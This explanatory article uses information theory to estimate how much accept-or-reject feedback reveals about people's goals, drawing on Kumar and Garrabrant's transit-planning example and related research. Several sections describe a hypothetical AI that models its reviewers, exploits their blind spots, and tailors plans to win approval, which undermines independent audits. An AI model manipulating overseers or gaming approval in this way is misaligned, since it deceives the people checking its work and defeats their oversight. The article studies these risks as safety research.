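# How information about human goals accumulates over many accept-or-reject responses to AI outputs

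## What an accept-or-reject response tells a system about a person's goals

When a person accepts or rejects an AI system's output, the decision gives a little information about what that person wants. Suppose a system uses a city's street map, population figures and budget to produce a transit plan with rail lines, bus routes and a timetable. A planner reads the plan and accepts it or sends it back. One such decision about one output is a *response*. A single response reveals very little, because a rejection might mean that the plan serves the outer suburbs badly, that it costs too much, or that the planner was tired. But the information accumulates as this planner and planners in other cities review more plans. Statistics and information theory describe this accumulation, and privacy research studies ways to limit it.

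Most developers welcome this information, and some makers of coding assistants train on which suggestions programmers accept. A smaller group of researchers wants very capable systems to know as little about people as possible, and in their view even information that accumulates slowly could be a problem.

### The case for systems that do not model people

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant (2019) argued for more work on such systems and gave the transit example. They write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. They use "human model" to mean what a system has learned about human preferences or thinking. One example is a program that accurately predicts whether people would say yes or no to a described outcome.

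In the story, engineers have built a system that they believe is safe, though they aren't sure. They test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on data from an invented city and then from a more unusual one. Its plans look sensible and come with supporting arguments and metrics. The real city must then decide whether to go ahead.

Kumar and Garrabrant think that how much the reviewers' approval shows about a plan depends on whether the system has a human model. If it has none, their approval is decent evidence that the plan is good, because nothing in the system was aimed at winning it. If it has one, the plan is suited partly to moving passengers and partly to winning approval, and the reviewers have only their own judgement to tell the two apart, so the engineers have lost an independent audit. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a mark reflects knowledge of the material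 if the student studied it, but skill at exams if the student drilled past papers.

Their other main worry is manipulation. A system with a good psychological model of its reviewers could work out which mistakes they make and which loopholes they overlook, so a fairly small error in building the system might lead it to use that model against them. They also worry that ordinary bugs could do more harm, and would much rather a programmer flipped a sign in an objective about puzzles than in one about human preferences.

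Kumar and Garrabrant admit that leaving out the human model does not get rid of the audit problem. Suppose that a system that knows nothing about people produces a flawed plan. Reviewers notice the flaw and reject the plan, and engineers debug the system and run it again. Over enough rounds, this process favours versions whose flaws the reviewers do not notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this "outer-loop optimisation". They consider it weaker than the pressure inside a system that models people, because such a system can check every candidate plan against a predicted human reaction before anyone sees it, whereas real reviewers step in only now and then. They give no numbers for this difference in frequency. Still, their argument implies that a system revised after people accept or reject its outputs cannot be wholly free of information about those people.

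Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, disagreed about what to conclude from this. He debated Garrabrant in February 2021, and Bensinger (2021) published the transcript as *Garrabrant and Shah on human modeling in AGI*. Shah's main objection is that people need to oversee how a powerful system reasons, and a system under such oversight will probably learn about its overseers to satisfy them. To keep human information out, developers would have to give up this oversight, which might greatly improve safety. He also doubts that a system without information about people could do many useful jobs.

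During the debate, the two men agreed that feedback on *results* can be nearly independent of the person who gives it, since any competent reviewer will reject a bridge design that fails a load test. Feedback on the *process*, meaning whether the reasoning looked right, depends much more on the reviewer. Shah guessed that process feedback might multiply the human information in a physics system by ten but add only about 1% in a sales system, which already contains a lot of it. He said he had made up the ten, but process feedback does seem to add proportionally more to the physics system. Shah said he had not appreciated this point before the debate.

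Garrabrant and Shah still disagreed about how well overseers can tell a system that reasons about people for legitimate purposes from one that is manipulating them. Garrabrant was very pessimistic about this, and Shah much less so. Garrabrant claimed only that avoiding human models carried different kinds of risk and that too few people were studying it, not that it was the safer plan overall. For sufficiently powerful systems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes using AI capabilities for oversight instead of relying purely on human overseers. People may then respond less often, but the AI overseer would presumably need some information about what people find acceptable.

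### Putting a number on the information

Measuring how much a response reveals requires an unknown quantity that the response gives information about. Here that quantity is the *goal parameter*, written θ, which represents what a person wants in a given model. It can be a number. For example, θ = 3 might mean that the planner would spend 3 million a year to cut the average journey by one minute. It can also be a vector of such numbers, or a choice from a list. Suppose for now that the planner's one overriding priority is either short journeys, low cost, wide coverage or quiet streets.

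*Entropy* measures uncertainty about an unknown quantity, in bits. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, then

H(θ) = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

If four priorities are equally likely, the entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits, which is the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the right one by halving the list each time. If the system is already 97% sure of one priority and gives the other three 1% each, little uncertainty remains, and the entropy is only about 0.24 bits.

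*Mutual information* is the average reduction in uncertainty about one quantity from observing another. For a response R,

I(θ; R) = H(θ) − H(θ | R),

where H(θ | R) is the average uncertainty that remains after the response. Suppose that a plan is fast and cheap but noisy and patchy, so that the planner accepts it under the first two priorities and rejects it under the others. Either answer leaves two candidates, the entropy falls from 2 bits to 1, and the response has carried 1 bit.

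A system can have mutual information with a person without containing anything that deserves to be called a model of that person. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle holds traces of whoever designed it. Garrabrant said in the 2021 discussion that he did not mean mutual information as the test of whether a system models humans, only that the right test would resemble it. Mutual information is useful here because it sets an upper limit on how much a system can know about a person, so a system with half a bit of information about a planner cannot have a detailed picture of that planner.

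### Why a response carries at most one bit

Mutual information is symmetric, so it also equals H(R) − H(R | θ): the uncertainty about the response beforehand, minus the uncertainty that would remain if one knew the person's goals. The second term cannot be negative, and therefore a response cannot carry more information about goals than its own entropy. For a response that is "accept" with probability p, that entropy is

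H(R) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

An accept-or-reject response can give a system at most 1 bit of information about a person's goals, and only when acceptance and rejection are equally likely. The limit falls to 0.81 bits when the person accepts 25% of outputs, 0.29 bits at 5% and 0.08 bits at 1%.

These are averages, and a single response can exceed them. If a plan suits exactly one of the four priorities, an acceptance, which happens a quarter of the time, identifies the priority and provides the full 2 bits. A rejection leaves three candidates and provides about 0.42 bits. The average, weighted by how often each occurs, is 0.81 bits. A planner who rejects nearly everything therefore gives a system very little information on most days, but much more on the rare day they accept a plan. The choice of plans also affects how quickly the system learns, since plans with an even chance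 of acceptance can yield the most information on average.

Actual responses fall below the ceiling because people are not perfectly consistent. Suppose a planner has one of two equally likely priorities, and accepts a certain plan 90% of the time under one and 10% of the time under the other. Acceptance and rejection are equally likely beforehand, so the ceiling is 1 bit, but the planner's inconsistency removes 0.47 bits and leaves 0.53 bits of information about the priority. If the planner accepts with the same probability under either priority, the response gives no information about θ. The rejection of a failing bridge is an extreme case, since every reviewer would reject it, so the rejection gives information about the bridge but none about how reviewers differ.

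All of this concerns the bare yes or no. A written comment, or an edit to the plan, can carry far more.

### How responses reach the system

Recording a response in a log does not by itself give the system any information. A company might store a million of the planners' accept-or-reject decisions in a database and never use them. The system that designs the networks would then contain none of the database's information about the planners. If the log is the only link between the planners and the system, the system can hold at most as much information about their goals as the log does, and how much it gets depends on how the responses reach it.

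Stored memory is the most direct way for a system to use past responses. If the system reads a file of earlier plans and responses before it starts a new job, it has access to the whole log without retraining, and each response provides up to one bit of information.

Training changes the system's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In reinforcement learning, the system makes an attempt and receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can be a person's yes or no. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that this kind of training takes in a roughly constant number of bits per attempt, however long the attempt is. In its example, a model tried about 10,000 mathematics problems 32 times each, which gives about 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The smallest set of add-on weights in the experiments had 3 million parameters, nearly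 ten times the number of bits. The rewards marked answers as correct or incorrect without a person judging them, so the example doesn't directly measure what a system learns about human goals. It does suggest that storage space in the model won't limit how much information about reviewers it can take in.

An accept-or-reject response carries little information relative to the work it judges. Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* considers tasks on which a model writes a million tokens (word fragments) and then learns only whether it succeeded, which gives it less than one bit of information. Even so, *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that this training often produces strong gains in as few as ten steps. The essay suggests this happens because the few bits all bear on the task and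 adjust a model that has already learned an enormous amount from text. The number of bits therefore limits what responses can reveal about θ, but does not determine how much they can change the system's behaviour. A model trained on a great deal of text about people may need very few bits to start catering to one particular group of reviewers.

Responses can also influence a system through selection between versions, as in Kumar and Garrabrant's outer loop. Developers build several versions, look at how people respond to each, and keep one. The system receives no individual responses, only the fact that this version was kept. With K versions, that fact can carry at most log₂ K bits. Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, worked out the equivalent result for a data analyst who computes many results and reports the most striking. When the data alone determine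 the choice, the information it carries about the data equals the entropy of the choice, which is at most the logarithm of the number of options. A team that picks one of eight transit systems therefore passes on at most 3 bits, however many responses it consulted.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) found that Meta privately tested 27 model variants on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote between answers from two anonymous models, before it released Llama 4. These votes were comparisons rather than accept-or-reject responses, but the same limit applies to selection based on either. Choosing one of 27 variants conveys at most about 4.75 bits of information.

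Even a few bits can distort an audit. Russo and Zou proved that selection inflates the winner's score, on average, by at most σ√(2I), where σ is roughly the size of the random error in each score and I is the information in natural units (one bit is about 0.69 of these). Choosing among 27 equally good versions takes less than 5 bits, but the limit is already about 2.6σ, so the winner could look clearly better than the rest by luck alone. This is a small case of Kumar and Garrabrant's worry.

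Systems selected using people's responses also tend to get information about people's goals in other ways. Companies that test models on Chatbot Arena can train on data they receive from the site. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of such data in a training mix from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test set of similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. They warn that this rewards fitting the Arena more than general quality.

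The log₂ K limit applies only if someone drew up the K versions without looking at the responses. An engineer who studies rejected plans and rewrites the code is choosing from all the programs they might have written, so K is astronomically large. The limit is then too high to matter, and only the information in the responses limits the total. Repetition also raises the limit, since ten rounds with eight fresh versions each allow up to 30 bits. Kumar and Garrabrant's view that the outer loop is the weaker pressure looks sound for a team that picks from a short list a few times, but much less secure for a team that debugs in detail for years.

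### What people want and what they approve of

Kumar and Garrabrant distinguish actual preferences from approval, which the discussion of the planner has so far treated as the same. Actual preferences are what people want upon reflection, and people may not have full access to them. Approval is what looks good to someone with limited time and information. An accept-or-reject response expresses approval, so it is informative about what a person wants only to the extent that approval and actual preferences correlate.

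Approval can carry much less information about what a person wants than about what they approve of. Suppose that a planner would want half of all plans on reflection, approves of half, and gives approval that matches the considered view 80% of the time in either case. A response that reports approval perfectly then carries 1 bit about approval but only 0.28 bits about what the planner wants. More responses do not necessarily close this gap. If planners regularly overlook maintenance costs, a thousand responses will show very precisely that maintenance costs do not affect acceptance, and a system that fits those responses closely will propose networks that the city cannot afford to run. The goal parameter that a system can estimate from responses is therefore whatever governs the responses, and reading it as what the person wants requires a further assumption. For an independent audit, leaking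 information about what governs approval is worse than leaking information about what the person wants, because the audit consists of approval.

A single response from one planner therefore conveys less than one bit, and often much less. There are two opposing claims about what happens over many responses. The first is that a *per-interaction limit*, an upper bound on the information about human goals that any single interaction may pass to the system, also bounds the total. The second is that any rate above zero, however small, will eventually give the system a detailed model of people.

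## How information grows when goals are fixed and responses are independent

Both claims are easiest to test in a simplified setting, where the planner's goals, θ, never change and each response depends only on those goals, the plan and chance. Statisticians call such responses independent given θ. One response helps a system predict the next only because it changes the system's estimate of θ, so it would not help someone who already knew the goals. Assuming independence rules out errors shared across responses, such as a flaw that the planner overlooks in every plan.

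*Cumulative information* is the mutual information between the goal parameter θ and all responses so far, I(θ; R₁, …, Rₙ). How fast it grows depends mainly on whether θ is a choice from a list, a fixed set of numbers, or something more complex.

### What each response adds

The chain rule of information theory splits the total into one term per response:

I(θ; R₁, …, Rₙ) = I(θ; R₁) + I(θ; R₂ | R₁) + … + I(θ; Rₙ | R₁, …, Rₙ₋₁).

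Each term is the information a response adds beyond the earlier ones. No term can exceed 1 bit, so n responses carry at most n bits. They usually carry far less, because later responses partly repeat what earlier ones revealed.

The planner in the earlier example has one of two equally likely priorities, and accepts a certain kind of plan 90% of the time under one and 10% of the time under the other. The first response provides 0.53 bits of information about which priority the planner has. If the planner accepts and then reviews another plan of the same kind, the system assigns an 82% probability to a second acceptance, so the second response has an entropy of only 0.68 bits. Of these, 0.47 bits come from the planner's inconsistency, and the other 0.21 are information about the priority. A third response adds 0.12 bits, bringing the total to 0.86 of the 1 bit needed to identify the priority.

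In general, the information a response adds about θ is the system's uncertainty about that response, given everything so far, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the system knew θ. The first quantity falls as the system gets better at predicting the planner, while the second stays the same. Xu and Raginsky (2020) proved in *Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* that if the cases a person judges are drawn at random from the same source, each response adds, on average, no more information than the one before it, and therefore no more than the mean of all responses so far.

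### Goals from a finite list

If the planner's goals come from a finite list, the total information cannot exceed the entropy of that list, since a system cannot remove more uncertainty than it started with. Kujala (2016), in *Asymptotic optimality of myopic information-based strategies for Bayesian adaptive estimation*, proved that the expected total is at most the logarithm of the number of options on the list, however the system selects what to show.

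Suppose that the planner has one of about a million equally likely sets of goals, which is 20 bits. Each plan either suits those goals or does not, and the planner gives the wrong response 30% of the time. The most that one response can carry is then

1 − H(0.3) = 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits,

where H(0.3) is the entropy of an event with a 30% chance. Learning all 20 bits therefore takes at least 20 / 0.119, or about 169 responses. If the planner is wrong 45% of the time, a response carries at most 0.0072 bits and the minimum rises to about 2,770. For a planner who reviews three plans a week, that is the difference between about a year and nearly 18 years. When responses are barely better than a coin flip, halving their advantage over chance quadruples the number needed.

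These figures are minimums, and a system gets close to them only if it keeps finding plans that about half of the remaining candidates, weighted by probability, would favour. If the responses contain errors, the system never becomes completely certain, but accepting 99% accuracy lowers the first minimum only from 169 to 167.

The goal parameter must also be *identifiable*, meaning that different values give different response probabilities. Suppose one of the planner's 20 bits concerns the colour of the trains, and the plans never mention colour. The responses can then provide at most 19 bits, however many plans the planner reviews.

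A finite list therefore partly supports the claim that any nonzero rate is eventually enough. Even very noisy responses will identify the right entry, as long as each keeps some minimum power to separate the candidates. But the system learns nothing beyond the list, and once it has identified the entry, a million more responses add almost nothing to the 20 bits.

### Goals described by a fixed number of quantities

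Many goals are matters of degree. For example, the amount the planner would spend each year to cut the average journey by one minute might be anything from 0 to 10 million. No finite number of yes-or-no questions can determine such a number exactly, so there is no finite list of possible goals whose entropy limits the total information that responses can provide.

Let θ be this amount in millions, and let c be what a given plan costs per minute saved. The planner nearly always accepts plans that cost much less than θ, nearly always rejects plans that cost much more, and wavers in between. A common way to model this is

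p = 1 / (1 + e^(c − θ)),

where p is the probability of acceptance. *Fisher information* measures how sharply one response distinguishes nearby values of θ. For an accept-or-reject response, it is

J(θ) = (dp/dθ)² / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is large when a small change in θ greatly changes the chance of acceptance. The denominator is the variance of the response, or how much it varies by chance. In this model J(θ) equals p(1 − p), which peaks at 0.25 when the planner is equally likely to accept or reject.

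Fisher information adds up over independent responses, so after n responses a good estimate of θ has a typical error of about 1/√(nJ). If every plan costs close to θ, the error is about 0.2 million after 100 responses and 0.02 million after 10,000. A hundred times as many responses gives one more decimal place of θ, or log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits.

The general law follows the same reasoning. The error in each quantity shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so the number of values that the system can tell apart grows in proportion to √n. The logarithm of √n is ½ log n, and with d separate quantities the information grows as (d/2) log n. Bialek, Nemenman and Tishby (2001), in *Predictability, complexity and learning*, credit Rissanen (1984) and Clarke and Barron (1990) with proving this kind of growth in full generality. In the form that Xu and Raginsky use, for large n,

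I(θ; R₁, …, Rₙ) ≈ (d/2) log(n / 2πe) + h(θ) + ½ E[log det J(θ)].

The result is in nats, the natural units of information (one nat is about 1.44 bits). The term h(θ) is a version of entropy for continuous quantities, and it is larger when the system starts with less information about θ. In the last term, J(θ) is a table of Fisher information for all d quantities, its determinant measures how sharp the responses are overall, and E averages over possible values of θ. Neither term grows with n. For the planner's single number, with plans that cost close to θ, the formula gives about 3.6 bits after 100 responses and 6.9 bits after 10,000.

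If ten numbers describe the planner's goals, going from 100 to 10,000 responses adds 5 × log₂ 100, or about 33 bits of information. When d numbers describe the goals, the nth response adds about d/(2n) nats, or 0.72d/n bits. With ten numbers, the 100th response adds about 0.07 bits and the 10,000th adds about 0.0007.

This total has no upper limit, because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + … grows without bound, but it grows very slowly. At ten plans a day, the planner would reach 10,000 responses in under three years. Gaining the next 33 bits would take until the millionth response, 274 years after the start.

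All of these later bits add decimal places to the same ten numbers. Although the total information grows without limit, it only makes the system more precise about things like how much the planner values a shorter journey, and reveals nothing about anything the ten numbers leave out.

The extra precision also improves predictions of the planner's decisions by less and less. Xu and Raginsky define the *minimum excess risk* as the gap between the best predictions a learner can make from data and the best it could make if it knew the true parameters. For yes-or-no predictions, they show that this gap is at most √(I/2), where I is the information, in nats, that the next response would add. With ten numbers, the bound is roughly 16 percentage points after 100 responses and 1.6 points after 10,000. A system with 10,000 responses would therefore predict the planner's decisions almost as well as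 one that knew the ten numbers exactly. Most of the harm from a system producing plans to suit its reviewers is possible long before the information stops growing.

The growth law holds only after enough responses. A response can carry at most 1 bit, but 0.72d/n can exceed 1 when n is small. With ten numbers, this affects only the first seven responses. With 100,000 numbers, the law cannot hold before about the 72,000th response, and until then the total information is limited mainly by the number of responses. A model of someone's goals with a very large number of parameters might never get past this early stage.

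Counting parameters can also mislead. Bialek and colleagues give an example with a single parameter that sets how rapidly a wave oscillates. With few data points, some very rapid wave will fit them better than the true one, so the estimate is badly wrong until there are enough data to rule out all the rapid waves. It then quickly approaches the right value. The growth law eventually holds, but if the range of possible waves is wide enough, nobody would collect enough data to see it.

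### Goals too rich for a fixed number of quantities

Ten numbers may not be enough to describe what a planner wants. As the walk to the nearest stop gets longer, the planner's approval might fall slowly at first, then steeply, then hardly at all. The curve might be different in a hilly district. A curve like this has no fixed number of parameters, and the system can estimate its shape in more detail as it collects more responses.

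Bialek and colleagues worked out how information grows in such cases using *predictive information*, the mutual information between the past and future of a data stream. If fixed but unknown parameters generate the stream, its past carries the same amount of information about its infinite future as about the parameters. Predictive information therefore equals cumulative information in this setting, but its definition still works when nobody can list the parameters.

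Their worked example is a system that learns the shape of a smooth probability distribution from n samples. The information grows in proportion to √n:

I ≈ 0.72 √(nL/l) bits,

where L is the width of the range and l sets how smooth the distribution is likely to be. In effect, the system divides the range into bins and makes them narrower as data arrive, so that the number of bins grows as √n. If L equals l, the formula gives about 7 bits after 100 samples, 72 after 10,000 and 720 after a million. Bialek and colleagues did this calculation for samples from a distribution. A smooth curve of approval should behave in a similar way, since there too the system can resolve more of the curve as responses accumulate.

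For other kinds of rich goals, information grows as other powers of n. Suppose the number of features the system can resolve grows as n^ν, with ν between 0 and 1. By the earlier rule, the nth response adds information in proportion to the number of features divided by n, which is n^(ν−1), so the total grows as n^ν. Bialek and colleagues expect smoother curves to give smaller powers and curves in more dimensions to give larger ones, but their arguments are rough, and they say full calculations remain difficult.

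Goals can be too rich to learn. A system can learn something useful from past responses only if the goals behind them have some regularity. If a planner's verdict on each plan had no connection with their verdict on any other, each recorded verdict would give the system up to one bit of information about the planner but would not help it predict the next response.

Bialek and colleagues showed how hard it can be to tell these kinds of growth apart by simulating three chains of a billion magnetic spins, each pointing up or down. One chain had a single fixed interaction between neighbouring spins, so longer stretches contained nothing more to learn. In another, they changed the strength of that interaction every 400,000 spins, which left one number to learn, and the predictive information grew logarithmically. In the last, they changed many interactions between near and distant spins, and the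 predictive information grew as a power of the chain's length. The total entropy of all three chains rose nearly in a straight line with length. The differences appeared only after they subtracted the part that grew in proportion to length, which is pure randomness. Similarly, a company cannot tell from the size of its response log how much the log contains about people's goals. As a log gets longer, the share of its information that helps with prediction falls towards zero, even when the amount keeps growing.

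Growth as a power of n gives more support to the claim that a small but nonzero rate leads to a detailed model, because new responses reveal new features of what the person wants as well as refining old ones. Bialek and colleagues see hints that language belongs in this class and suggest that many real learning tasks do. They did not study human goals, but people describe what they want in language, and their wishes depend on context in many ways, so a short list of numbers is probably only a rough description of those goals.

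### When the system chooses what to show

So far, the plans have not been chosen for how much the system would learn from the planner's response. A system that chooses its outputs for this purpose can learn more from each one. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (Bıyık, 2022) explains this with the same subtraction as before. The expected information is the system's uncertainty about the answer minus the person's own uncertainty when giving it. The most informative output is therefore one where the system cannot predict the response but the person can decide easily.

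The system learns little from a response it could already predict, whether the person was almost certain to accept the output or almost certain to reject it. In the cost example, a plan with a 99% chance of acceptance has a Fisher information of about 0.01, compared with 0.25 for a plan with an even chance, so the system would need about 25 times as many responses to reach the same precision. Most commercial systems try to produce outputs that people will accept, and the better they get at this, the less they learn from each response.

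A response can have an even chance of acceptance and still reveal little about the user's goals. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) considers a household robot that has to learn how fast its user wants it to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. An established method called volume removal looks for the question that would rule out the most possibilities, so it might ask the user to choose between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second. The user can hardly tell these apart, so the answer is close to a coin flip. Bıyık and colleagues proved that, by this method's own measure, no question is better than a choice between two identical options. The method works in practice only because its search usually stops at a different question.

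Bıyık's thesis compares volume removal with choosing questions by expected information. In the simulations, a robot asked a user which of two movements they preferred, to learn how much weight the user gave to features such as speed and distance from other vehicles. The four tasks were an abstract control problem, driving, tossing an object into a basket, and reaching with an arm. Both methods chose from the same 500,000 random pairs, and Bıyık repeated each experiment 100 times with different goals. The robot learned faster with the information method in all four tasks, and the simulated users gave fewer wrong answers, especially early on. Adding an "about equal" answer helped volume removal considerably, but the robot still learned more slowly with it than with the information method.

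Bıyık then tested the methods with 15 people on the simulated driving and tossing tasks and 12 people on a physical robot arm. Each person answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order. They rated the information method's questions as easier in all three tasks. In driving and tossing, they could also tell that method's options apart more often, and they preferred the final behaviour the robot learned from it.

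These studies are small and use comparisons between two options, whereas the report's planner accepts or rejects a single option. Both methods actively choose their questions, so the experiments do not show how much a system gains by choosing outputs compared with not choosing them. The experiments do support the idea that a person's own uncertainty reduces what a system can learn.

Choosing outputs well has little effect on long-run growth. Early on, the system can find plans that the planner can judge easily but whose acceptance the system cannot predict. Once it knows θ closely, it is unsure of the response only when the planner also wavers, so each response yields little information. Kujala considered a greedy system that always picks the output expected to yield the most information from the next response. He proved that, if response probabilities change smoothly with θ, no other way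 of choosing outputs gives a more precise estimate in the long run, as measured by the overall spread of the remaining uncertainty. The error with this strategy still shrinks as 1/√n, so the total information still grows as (d/2) log n.

Good choices give the system an early gain in information that then stays the same size. If they raise the Fisher information about 25-fold for each of ten numbers, the gain is about 23 bits, the same as from having 25 times as many responses.

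It is less clear how well greedy choice does over the first few dozen outputs. Bıyık and colleagues claimed in 2019 that it was guaranteed to come close to the best possible sequence. Bıyık wrote in a later thesis that there is no such guarantee, because the mathematical property behind it does not hold when each question depends on earlier answers. Kujala's proof applies only to the long run.

Growth can be faster in one important exception, when the system chooses which plans to show. Suppose a planner accepts every plan that costs less than θ and rejects every plan that costs more. If the system always shows a plan in the middle of the remaining range, each response provides one bit, and ten responses narrow the range from 10 million to about 10,000. Even a planner who is wrong 30% of the time could keep providing 0.119 bits per response, if the error rate did not rise for plans very close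 to θ. In both cases, the total would grow in proportion to n, the number of responses. If the plans came at random, even the perfectly consistent planner would provide only about log₂ n bits in total.

Real people are unlikely to be this precise. They become less reliable when the options are nearly the same, as in the choice between 4.9 and 5.1 metres per second, so information grows only logarithmically. Logarithmic growth is therefore the better default assumption for goals described by a fixed set of numbers.

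Bıyık proves that a greedy system that accounts for the burden of asking questions should stop when even the best question's burden outweighs the value of its information. If ten numbers describe the goals, and each question's burden equals the value of 0.01 bits, the rule 0.72d/n puts this point at around 720 responses. Products that record responses during ordinary use have no such stopping point, since each extra response adds almost no burden.

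### Why a learner may extract less

The growth laws describe the information that the responses contain about a person's goals. A learner with no other access to the person can lose some of this information but cannot add to it. This is the data-processing inequality, which also applied to the company's log. Xu and Raginsky prove a general form of it.

A simple summary of the responses can lose all the information they carry about a person's goals. Suppose that a planner cares only about speed or only about cost, with equal probability, and always judges consistently. The planner reviews one plan that is fast but expensive and another that is slow but cheap. The two responses reveal the planner's priority, which is 1 bit of information. But the number of acceptances is one in either case, so a system that stores only that number has no information about the priority.

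The learner's assumptions can also limit what it learns. If a system represents the planner with five numbers when the responses depend on ten, its estimates of the best-fitting five will become very precise, but further responses will not reveal the rest unless someone changes the model.

Reinforcement learning loses further information. *LoRA Without Regret* estimates that it provides a constant number of bits per attempt, regardless of the attempt's length. The data-processing inequality explains why length does not matter. The system produced the attempt, so only the score can add new information about the person. If the score is a yes or no, the update contains at most 1 bit of that information.

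The argument gives the correct maximum, but a constant amount per attempt overstates what a system learns about fixed goals. Thinking Machines' example had about 320,000 attempts and therefore up to 320,000 bits. If these had instead been accept-or-reject responses from a planner whose goals can be described by ten numbers, the growth law would give 5 × log₂ 320,000, or about 91 bits, plus a constant that depends on the starting uncertainty and the sharpness of the responses. The responses could carry the full 320,000 bits only if each one were completely unpredictable from all the earlier ones and yet completely determined by the planner's goals.

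Common training methods can discard some of even this smaller amount of information. Many score each attempt relative to the average for the same task, so the system learns from the differences between better and worse attempts. If a person accepts all 32 attempts at a task, every relative score is zero and the weights do not change. When people already like a system's outputs, and each attempt independently has a 99% chance of acceptance, this happens for about 72% of tasks.

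## Correlated responses and the ceiling they can impose

The growth laws assume that each response depends only on the planner's goals, the plan and chance. In practice, responses also share errors. A planner in a bad mood is harsh on every plan that afternoon, and one who never thinks about maintenance costs overlooks them in every plan. Errors like these can stop a system from learning more about the planner's goals, even while it gets better at predicting what the planner will approve.

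### Why responses agree

Responses can agree because they reflect the same goals. In the earlier example with two equally likely priorities, any two responses to the same kind of plan agree 82% of the time, a correlation of 0.64. The system learns which priority the planner has from this agreement.

Responses can also agree because they share an error, which might come from a mood, a habit, or an interface whose maps make every rail line look shorter than it is. Averaging removes errors that differ from one response to the next, but not the shared one.

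Finally, responses tend to agree when the system shows nearly the same output twice. If it moves one bus stop and shows the plan again, the planner will probably repeat the earlier answer, along with any misjudgement of that plan, so the second response adds very little information about the planner's goals.

Neuroscientists face the same problem when they study how groups of nerve cells represent what an animal sees. *Neural population coding* describes the usual distinction between two kinds of correlation. Signal correlation measures how similarly two cells' average responses change from one stimulus to another, while noise correlation measures how their responses vary together when the stimulus stays the same. Here the planner's goals correspond to the stimulus, so only correlation that remains when the goals are fixed makes responses redundant. A company that computes correlations directly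 from its response log mixes the two kinds. In the example with two priorities, it would find a correlation of 0.64 and might conclude that most responses were redundant, even though the errors are independent.

### The effective number of responses

Suppose that each response provides a rough estimate of one quantity, with an error of variance σ², and that the errors of any two responses have correlation r. The average of n such estimates has variance

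(σ²/n) × (1 + (n − 1)r).

The 1 in the brackets comes from each response's own error, and (n − 1)r comes from the error it shares with the other n − 1 responses. With m independent responses, the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the *effective number of responses*:

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

As n grows, this number approaches 1/r and never passes it.

| Responses | r = 0.01 | r = 0.05 | r = 0.2 |
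|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 6.9 | 3.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 17 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 19.6 | 5.0 |
| 10,000 | 99 | 20 | 5.0 |
| Ceiling | 100 | 20 | 5 |

With a correlation of only 0.05, 100 responses count as 17 and 10,000 count as 20.

*The geometry of information coding in correlated neural populations* (Azeredo da Silveira and Rieke, 2021) derives the same factor for yes-or-no responses. They calculate how well the number of firing cells distinguishes two stimuli when identical nerve cells either fire or stay silent. In their example, with a correlation of 0.1, which they describe as typical for the retina and cortex, the signal-to-noise ratio is about 9 with 100 cells and 10 with 1,000. If the cells were independent, the ratios would be 100 and 1,000.

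Their formula also applies to a planner. Suppose the planner accepts a kind of plan 60% of the time under one priority and 40% under the other. After 10,000 independent responses, the expected numbers of acceptances under the two priorities would be about 41 standard deviations apart, so the system would almost never confuse them. If the errors have a correlation of 0.05, the gap never exceeds about 1.8 standard deviations, no matter how many responses the system collects. With a bell-shaped shared error, the system would pick the right priority at most about 82% of the time, and the responses would provide less than half of the 1 bit needed to identify the priority.

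A ceiling appears only when the same error affects every response. Suppose the planner reviews ten plans a day and the correlation of 0.05 comes from the planner's mood, which varies independently from day to day. Each day's ten responses then count as 6.9 independent responses, and the 10,000 responses collected over 1,000 days count as about 6,900. If the correlation comes from a lifelong habit instead, the same 10,000 responses count as about 20.

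Asking about near-copies of the same plan can correlate the errors in a person's responses, as a mood can. If the errors on ten near-copies have a correlation of 0.8, the ten responses count as about 1.2 independent ones. A system that shows several near-copies of each plan before moving on to a new one wastes most of its questions, but its information keeps growing. The information reaches a ceiling if the system never moves on from variations of one plan.

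### Errors that look like a change of goals

The harm a correlation does depends on more than its size. The best-developed account of this is the theory of *information-limiting correlations* in neuroscience. *Scaling of sensory information in large neural populations* explains that, under this theory, the only component of shared noise that limits information in large groups of cells is the one that shifts their activity exactly as a small change in the stimulus would.

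*Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations* describes how such noise could arise. The cortex receives its input from a smaller group of cells, so it inherits any noise in that input. The inherited noise looks the same as a signal, and adding more cortical cells cannot average it away. Similarly, if a planner relies on a summary that understates the cost of every plan by half a million, they will accept and reject the same plans as someone willing to spend half a million more.

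The ceiling follows directly. Let ε be the variance of the part of the error that imitates a change in θ, and let J be the Fisher information in one response. After n responses, the squared error in the estimate of θ is about

1/(nJ) + ε.

The first term shrinks as responses accumulate, but the second stays the same, so the total Fisher information can never exceed 1/ε.

In the earlier cost example, θ was in millions and J was 0.25 for plans that cost close to θ. A shared error of about 0.45 million gives ε = 0.2 and a ceiling of 1/(εJ) = 20 responses, the same ceiling as for r = 0.05. After 10,000 responses, the system's typical error is still about 0.45 million, compared with 0.02 million if the errors were independent.

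Such errors are also hard to detect. If the system mostly shows plans that the planner is 99% likely to accept, J is about 0.01, and the correlation between two responses due to the shared error is only εJ = 0.002. An analyst could easily miss a correlation that small, but the system still cannot estimate θ to better than about 0.45 million.

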